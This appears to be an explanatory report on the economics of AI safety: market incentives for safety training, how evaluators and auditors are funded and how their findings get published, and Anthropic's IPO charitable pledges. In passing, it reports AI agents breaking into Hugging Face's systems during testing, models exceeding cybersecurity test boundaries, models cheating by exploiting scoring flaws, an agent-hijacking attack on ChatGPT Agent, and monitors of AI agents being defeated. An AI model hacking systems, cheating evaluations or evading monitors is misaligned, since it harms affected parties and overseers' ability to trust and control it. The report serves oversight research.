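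A survey by a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI had similar results. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 non-randomly chosen executives at large companies and found that 78% used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. The executives attributed Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis to rapid gains in capability.

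Over a third of these buyers preferred closed models, which run under their developer's control, partly for data security. The same venture firm, a16z, had earlier found that larger companies were more likely than smaller ones to use open models such as Llama, often so they could run them on their own machines and keep their data in-house. Concern for data security can therefore lead buyers to either kind of model, and neither choice is much evidence of whether the model is safe for anyone else.

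The evidence fits a market in which buyers consider only models that are secure enough, then choose among them on performance. Anthropic's former head of sales told Kahn that reliability had always been "table stakes" for the company, meaning the minimum needed to compete. None of the surveys included a question about how much buyers would pay for a safer model of equal ability. Their answers would test Amodei's claim.

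Amodei has qualified the claim himself. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. In remarks that Fortune (2025) added to an earlier story, he said that Anthropic's safety work makes the pressure "even harder" and that he thinks the company does more of this work than others do. If buyers paid for all of the safety work, the pressure would ease.

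### A market with one provider and several firms

Economic theory helps explain why safety can be profitable and still be underfunded. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers. Tsoy assumes the provider doesn't, so it invests in safety only because a safer model earns higher fees.

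The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses, including a small baseline, and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own data. The term a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β sets how quickly extra data reduces this preventable cost.

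A firm adds data until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Let λ be the price of a unit of data, and A the profit a firm loses for each unit that its cost c rises. The firm then wants a combined level of safety training, k + n^ρ, equal to

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

It makes up whatever the provider has left undone, and adds nothing if the provider has already reached this level.

Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes some customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move. Firms that coordinated to maximise joint profit would replace A with a smaller number, A_ind, where

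A / A_ind = (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

In this formula, m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is 1, the firms aim for about 53% more safety training than would maximise industry profit.

The public may still get too little safety. If consumers' gains count as well as profits, the best level in this example is about 3.5% above what the firms choose, and that calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Competition can also reduce safety spending, because each additional firm cuts the others' sales, which lowers A and therefore k_m.

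The provider's incentives depend on the fee. Let S be what a firm gains from using the model, and F the part of a fixed subscription fee that exceeds the cost of running it. Tsoy uses a standard bargaining rule in which the two sides settle on the fee that maximises

(S − F)^(1−φ) × F^φ,

where φ is the provider's bargaining power. The answer is F = φS, so a provider with φ = 0.5 gets half the surplus and the firm keeps the other half.

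The provider pays the full cost of its safety training but collects only this share of the benefit. While the firms are still adding training of their own, its most profitable level is

n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where λ_p is the price of its data. The level that maximises industry profit has the same formula without φ. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider does only a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. The firms would all benefit from paying it to do more, but each one negotiates separately, after the provider has already chosen its spending.

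In this case the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the finished products less safe, because each firm tops up to k_m. Five agencies each pay to remove a fault that the provider could have removed once. A shortfall can reduce safety when the provider does so much training that the firms add none. The provider's limited share still discourages it from training more, but competition makes each firm willing to pay more for safety than the industry would collectively. In the five-firm example with subscription fees, the provider trains less than would maximize industry profit if φ is below about 0.43.

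Tsoy also works out the effects of regulation, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Intervention | Effect on safety training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level for the firms' products | None up to k_m. Above it, the combined level rises and the provider does at least as much as before | Firms may stop using the model |
| Minimum level for the provider's model | The provider does more and the firms may do less. The combined level rises only if the minimum is high enough | The provider may leave the market |
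| Higher fines for accidents | The combined level rises | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidy to the firms | The combined level rises if the firms do training of their own | Public cost |
| Subsidy to the provider | The combined level rises if the firms do none of their own | Public cost |
| New liability for the provider | Rises if training can prevent most of the accidents, but may otherwise fall | Lower profits leave less to invest |
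| Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider | None | The provider passes on the cost in higher fees |

A minimum level for either the firms or the provider can reduce the combined level of training only if companies give up the model or leave the market. Tsoy contrasts this with a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak rules can backfire, and attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

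The last row of the table suggests that lawmakers needn't worry about whether the developer or the firm using its model is liable, as long as whichever is liable can pay. A company without enough assets to cover the damage from a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one, as Trout points out, so moving liability to a richer company could improve safety.

Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. For these errors, it supports a limited version of Amodei's claim: a provider that never pays for an accident can still profit from safety, provided that its customers pay. The paper uses no market data, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is in practice.

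### Research that rivals can use

In Tsoy's model, the provider collects a fee from everyone who benefits from its safety training, but a company that publishes a new safety method collects nothing from the rivals who copy it. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and its results are worth $40 million to each of five companies. The project would create $200 million of value, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, while the other four would each gain $40 million.

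Trout argues that this problem leads AI companies to do too little exploratory safety research. Improvements to an established method such as RLHF go straight into a company's own product. Newer fields, such as controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, need more basic research, which has large upfront costs and produces results that spread easily. Competition makes the problem worse because each company has fewer sales from which to recover those costs.

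Car insurance offers a possible remedy. Insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. According to Trout, three insurers cover 80% of the market, so they can cooperate more easily than millions of drivers, and they benefit from fewer accidents whichever manufacturer makes the safer car. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the AI companies might own jointly. Research would then benefit the organisation that paid for it. However, Trout expects insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to their customers' products. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the idea, but says the company did not fund the research.

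The theory is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the research that companies would have done if they had kept all the benefits. RLHF is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI paid for years of exploratory work that its rivals later adopted, but it still gained a better product. Spillovers should therefore discourage research most when it has no foreseeable product. Outside funding for that research is also least likely to replace money that a company would have spent anyway. Once a safety method exists, though, copying is good for the public, because a method protects more people when every company uses it than when its inventor keeps it secret.

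### Safer use and more use

Better safeguards reduce the risk of each use, but they can also increase the number of uses. The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the risk per use. In this invented example, a safeguard halves the risk and use triples:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10 million | 30 million |
| Serious accidents per million uses | 2 | 1 |
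| Serious accidents per month | 20 | 30 |

Accidents rise by half even though each use is safer. In general, a safeguard that removes a fraction s of the risk per use lowers the total number of accidents only if use grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − s). That limit is a doubling of use if the safeguard halves the risk, and a tenfold increase if it removes 90%.

Whether the safeguard caused the extra accidents depends on why use grew. If use would have tripled anyway, because the model had become cheaper or more capable, there would have been 60 accidents without the safeguard, and it prevented 30 of them. If use tripled only because of the safeguard, the safeguard added ten accidents. The surveys of business customers can't separate these cases, since models improved in many ways at once. But the example of Salesforce's clients in finance and health care suggests that security attracts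 customers whose mistakes could have serious consequences.

More accidents may be acceptable if the people at risk also get the benefits, which in this example tripled along with use. That defence fails when the people at risk never chose to use the product. It is weakest for catastrophes, where a single accident may be irreversible. If each use carries a two-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, ten million uses carry a total chance of about 2%. Halving the risk per use while tripling the number of uses raises the total to about 3%.

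An appendix to Tsoy's paper has a similar result. Safety training lowers the firms' costs, so they produce more, and some accidents happen however well the model is trained. Counting harm to consumers can therefore reduce the best level of safety spending if training can prevent only a small part of that harm, but raises it if training can prevent most of the harm.

Sales are only one reason for the increase. Another is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each step seem safer. A company whose AI agent has processed invoices for a year without a mistake might let it make payments unsupervised. The agent may make no more errors than before, but each one could cost far more. Developers can do the same by using good safeguards to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

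Market demand makes this more likely because it directs money to fixing frequent, visible faults. These fixes prevent many of the small accidents that would have kept users cautious, but they don't necessarily make a rare disaster less likely. A good everyday record is therefore weak evidence that a system is ready for work where one failure could be disastrous.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

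If buyers won't pay to protect third parties, governments can require companies to do it. Critics reply that such rules mainly protect the companies that already lead the market. Kahn reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win rules that it was best placed to follow. *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026), an article about the dispute over slowing AI in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the economic argument that high safety thresholds favour companies that already have computing power, data, staff and compliance departments, while raising costs for start-ups, open-source developers and universities. The article adds that Anthropic's motives looked suspect because it called for common standards while preparing to sell shares to the public.

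The cost argument is sound for any rule with a large fixed cost. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate at the end of 2025, and 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million.

But the market was already concentrated, and safety rules had contributed little to that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 77% of business use in the 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, before California passed the AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. Buyers' caution also favours established suppliers over start-ups, and would do so even if governments required nothing. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of large companies preferred existing suppliers where they had the choice, and trust was one of their reasons.

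Safety demands don't always favour market leaders. Tsoy cites a 2025 study in which Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt examine a market that companies can enter only if their models are safe enough compared with others. According to its title, having to train for safety as well as performance "reduces barriers to market entry".

Kahn describes California's law as requiring developers of powerful models to disclose how they guard against catastrophe. Limiting the requirement to these models spares most start-ups and university groups, though it would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

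Anthropic's political position in 2025 also makes a simple explanation based on self-interest less convincing. Its support for regulation drew hostility from senior officials, and Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for technology leaders. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since a company can pursue its interests badly. The critics have interests too, because, as 吕 notes, chip companies and investors want spending on computing to continue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who opposed a slowdown in September 2026.

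A safety rule can both reduce risk and protect incumbents, so a rule that would profit Anthropic isn't necessarily bad. The concern about protecting incumbents is strongest when the leading companies write the standards themselves, or when every developer must pay the same fixed cost regardless of what its model can do. It is much weaker for a disclosure requirement that applies only to the most capable models, whose failures could harm people who never bought them.

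## Who pays evaluators and auditors, and how their results are used

A rule that makes AI developers disclose their risks does little unless someone outside the company can check the disclosures. Evaluators do part of this by testing models, for example to see whether one can break into a computer network. Auditors check a company's claims and procedures, including whether staff followed its safety policy. Many organisations do both jobs. Evaluators and auditors need money, computing power and access to unreleased models, all of which the companies they examine can supply.

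### Where four evaluators get their money

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, relies on donations. It has taken no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a little more from a contract with the European AI Office. Its budget has grown quickly. In late 2025, it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

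Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has moved from donations toward selling its services. Open Philanthropy recommended a $2,178,700 grant to support it, but at the end of 2024 Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social mission alongside profit. It said it was changing because a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work.

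Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investment from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation.

Irregular, a security testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it. It also pays other evaluators. It has supported METR and hired Apollo to develop tests for deception.

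| Evaluator | Legal form | Main income | What developers provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations | Access and free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Fees, investment and some donations | Access and fees |
| Irregular | Company | Investment and fees | Access and offers of payment |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxes | Access under voluntary agreements |

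Fees can be a steadier income than donations, but they make the company being evaluated a customer. Apollo's rules guard well against fees that reward a good result, but they can't stop a company that dislikes a harsh report from paying in full and hiring someone else next time. Apollo is also developing software to monitor AI coding agents, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of building or using agents. It may end up selling products to the companies it evaluates, much as accounting firms once sold consulting to the clients they audited. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and can put its mission first. This provides some protection, but a board can't easily tell whether a report has been softened or is just careful.

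Donations can also create conflicts of interest, because some donors own shares in AI companies. But donations let an evaluator choose its own questions, which METR gives as a reason for relying on them.

### Access as a form of payment

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors cash, free use of its models or other help with the cost of running them, though some decline. An evaluator that turns down free use of a released model can buy access as any customer can, if a donor will pay. The research non-profit Epoch AI lists a $600,000 grant for computing in *Funders*. But no donor can buy early access to an unreleased model, because only the developer can grant it.

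The investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how this affects a report. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which takes no pay for such work, investigated with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, reports that the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. It says they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

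OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that other developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This pressure came from the need for future access, so banning fees would not have removed it.

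Government evaluators have the same weakness as long as their access is voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A government has more ways to respond if a company withdraws, but it may also want that company's investment.

### From access to publication

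METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed these steps:

1. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement. Inside the organisation, METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive within small groups.
2. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer, and received updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.
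3. METR ran the model on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can complete.
4. METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.
5. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved METR's account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the published version.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released show that assessors must submit anything they want to publish for written approval, and that the contracts treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor that found something alarming in an unreleased model would need OpenAI's permission to warn the public. OpenAI says it reviews reports for accuracy and confidentiality. METR's disclosure lets readers take this influence into account, but they can't see what the review changed.

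METR has also tried examining several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided METR with their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR prepared private reports before publishing its overall assessment. Examining companies together makes it harder for one to get special treatment, though each still has to agree to take part.

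### What a time horizon measures

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people take on each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a task four times as long as the horizon has a 20% chance of success, and the model needs tasks no longer than a quarter of the horizon to reach 80%. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself runs.

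The estimates are rough. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about nine months of progress. The test is also too easy for recent models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

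Cheating adds another source of error. Suppose a model appears to complete 60% of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, but half of those successes come from exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. With b = 1, the horizon is 24 hours if the exploits count as successes and about 7 hours if they count as failures. Both treatments can be justified. The lower figure is closer to what a customer can expect the model to do without cheating, but counting exploits as failures hides the model's skill at finding them, which is dangerous.

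### Restraining a developer and helping it

None of the four evaluators can order a company to withhold a model. Their results restrain a developer mainly when the company has promised to act at a certain threshold. METR prototyped this approach, in which developers add safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and many companies have since adopted policies based on it. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it tested whether an attacker could train the model to reach the "High" danger level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and changed the test in response, but the release decision remained its own.

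Evaluations can also help developers. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the model had a longer time horizon than its predecessors and judged it a low-risk improvement. A sales team could cite the longer time horizon, and the low-risk judgment makes a release easier to defend. Surveys of business buyers suggest that performance drives most of their choices, so independent evidence of performance has commercial value even when the evaluator publishes it as a warning.

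Security tests improve the product more directly. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts at first thought an attacker could not exploit them, but then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session. OpenAI credits such collaborations with producing stronger safeguards and "increasing adoption of AI". The testing made users safer, and it also meant that a public body did some of OpenAI's quality control.

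A test can also become a training target. Developers can measure a model with automatically scored tasks and train one on similar tasks. According to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*, Anthropic offered in 2024 to pay outside organisations to build new tests. Some would measure dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, but others would measure help with scientific research and conversation in many languages, which the company's own engineers want to improve. A test can also become a training target without a developer's funding, as happened with GPQA, a science benchmark that began as a tool for oversight research.

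### Whether to publish capability findings

METR argues for publishing on the grounds that the world needs early warning of dangerous abilities. Without outside measurements, governments and the public have to rely on the companies' own claims, which are based on different tests and come from people with products to sell. A consistent series of measurements also shows how fast abilities are changing, which helps legislators judge how soon a rule must take effect.

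The objection to publishing evaluation results is that investors and rivals read them too. Steadily rising scores that worry a regulator can also lead investors to expect higher sales and show competitors that a line of research is worth copying. If publication raises spending on AI, it could bring forward the abilities that the evaluator was trying to warn about.

How much this matters depends on whether readers learn something they wouldn't have discovered anyway. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves, so publishing results helps the public much more than it helps them. Unreleased models are a harder case because rivals may learn more from the results, but the public has no other source, and a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Christiano's argument about RLHF, that people who underestimate AI for longer may invest faster when they find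 out, also applies here. On balance, the case for publishing overall results seems stronger, because the companies that could act on them fastest already have their own measurements.

The argument for publishing is weaker for details. An evaluator can publish a time horizon and its uncertainty while keeping the test tasks private, which makes the tasks harder to train on. Descriptions of successful attacks can help criminals. Apollo starts every new project at its most restrictive level of secrecy, and its staff must justify sharing more.

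### Inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

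Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

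A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner.

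OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with about the same access as Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
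| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Findings with approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, using selected models and records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that remain internal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

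METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed. METR's proposals in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may hide evidence of worse problems.

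Mowshowitz concludes that the OpenAI pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are brief, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, which seems right given its audience.

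A company can allow criticism and still control the evidence, as the terms for Apollo's work at OpenAI show. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months there, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that they can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but they would have to trust Apollo's judgement of how much it mattered.

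Companies have legitimate reasons for some limits on evaluators. They worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival, and hackers target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. These problems justify careful handling of model files and attack methods, but they are a poor reason to keep an evaluator from asking whether staff followed a safety policy.

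Close access has already produced some public findings. In two separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities both times. In October and November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The OpenAI pilots are too recent to judge by their results.

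### Rules that create demand

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page agreement lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but it doesn't specify how evaluators should work and sets no penalties. It has still affected demand for evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. A vague public standard can weaken a specific promise by giving a company something easier to comply with.

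The accord may improve safety without slowing AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. The danger in each month is

[h + kv] × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having a model at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each step upward, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Audits can lower the danger by getting companies to do more safety research, which raises S. They leave each company with the same reason to increase v, because it still gains from arriving first.

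In Gan's main scenario, companies give 5% of their computing to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising the safety share to 25% at every company reduces that chance to 53.6%. A shared limit on research speed reduces it to 4.1% and lengthens the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition to fit an assumed speed, so the figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict outcomes. The conclusion about the accord also assumes that auditors cannot stop work. If an auditor could delay a training run until the company fixed a fault, audits would limit speed as well.

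An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 can make demand for audits more dependable by requiring developers to buy a service they could otherwise cancel. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Amodei has proposed federal-style rules that include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, alongside limits on the speed of development.

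These laws would tie evaluators more closely to the industry's growth. An evaluator that charges per model earns more when companies release more models, unlike one that relies on donations. Mandatory audits also attract new firms, some of which may compete by being lenient. Apollo's published norms mention the danger of a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality.

### Evidence from bonds and pollution

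Other industries have let companies choose and pay the people who judge them. Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were riskier or expected to bring in larger fees, which suggests that the fees influenced the ratings.

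Letting developers choose their own evaluators can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators are right on average but differ in strictness, with standard deviation σ. If strictness follows a bell curve and a developer always hires the most lenient, its results will look about 0.85σ better than they should. With ten evaluators to choose from, the figure is about 1.5σ. A larger market for audits could therefore make the results less reliable, unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

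*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of that remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which they assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

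The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. AI has few frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, which leaves less room for random assignment. A fund financed by a levy on developers, or the shared insurer that Trout proposes, could still choose the evaluator and set the fee. Repeat measurements may be harder to arrange in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney with another instrument, but a second AI evaluator would need access to the same unreleased model, records and staff as the first, and developers currently decide who gets that access.

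## How the wealth of AI companies funds safety organisations

METR can refuse fees from AI companies because donors pay for its work. But some of the donors most interested in AI safety hold much of their wealth in shares of those companies, so the money available to safety organisations rises and falls with the industry. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026, is an example.

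Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, the sale raised $93.5 billion before costs, including extra shares that the underwriters (the banks running the sale) had an option to buy. Totals that leave out those shares are lower. The charitable money depends on other shares, which Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside or promised, and none of the $93.5 billion is a donation.

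### What Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised

The seven founders have made the largest pledge, to give away 80% of their equity. Their holdings in the amended prospectus, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.70 billion shares. Eighty percent of that is 1.36 billion shares, worth $113 billion at the offering price, close to the $112 billion KSL reported. The holdings include stock options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares covered by voting proxies, so the founders may own somewhat less. The pledges are also voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

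Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund can't use the shares to support political contributions or lobbying.

Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charities of their choice. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, says the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, using a share price of about $95.

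| Commitment | Shares | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | About 1.36 billion | $113 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic |
| Company match | At least 550 million | $46 billion | Employees |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million (estimate) | $20 billion | Employees |

If these commitments don't overlap, they come to about 3 billion shares, worth $250 billion at the offering price. That is about 18% of the company, slightly less than the "roughly 20 per cent" that Anthropic says it has dedicated to the public good, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion is smaller mainly because it leaves out the founders.

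### How the share price sets the budget

The value of a donation in shares depends on their price when the donor sells or gives them. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50. Within their first four days of trading, they fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November before closing at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

| Share price | Value of the fund's 850 million shares | Value of the founders' pledges |
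|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (first trade) | $95 billion | $152 billion |
| $95 (TechCrunch's estimate) | $81 billion | $129 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $71 billion | $113 billion |
| $75.61 (low on 24 November) | $64 billion | $103 billion |

If the fund spent 5% of its value each year, a common rate for American foundations, it would spend about $4.0 billion at $95 a share and $3.5 billion at $83. The difference of about $500 million a year is seven times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months.

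The fund also gains more from growth than an ordinary shareholder. Anthropic's board can give it another 2% of the company's shares each time the valuation rises by half, starting at a share price of about $124.50. At that price, the original 5% would be worth $106 billion and a 7% stake about $148 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the fund's value.

Some philanthropists see an advantage in safety donors holding AI shares, a strategy they call mission hedging. They argue that these donors have more to spend when the industry grows, which is when safety work is most needed. The argument is reasonable if share prices and danger rise together. But share prices follow expected profits, and a serious AI accident could lower them just as the need for safety work increased. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, as when Anthropic's fell in November during a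 wider sell-off of technology shares.

### How much could reach safety work

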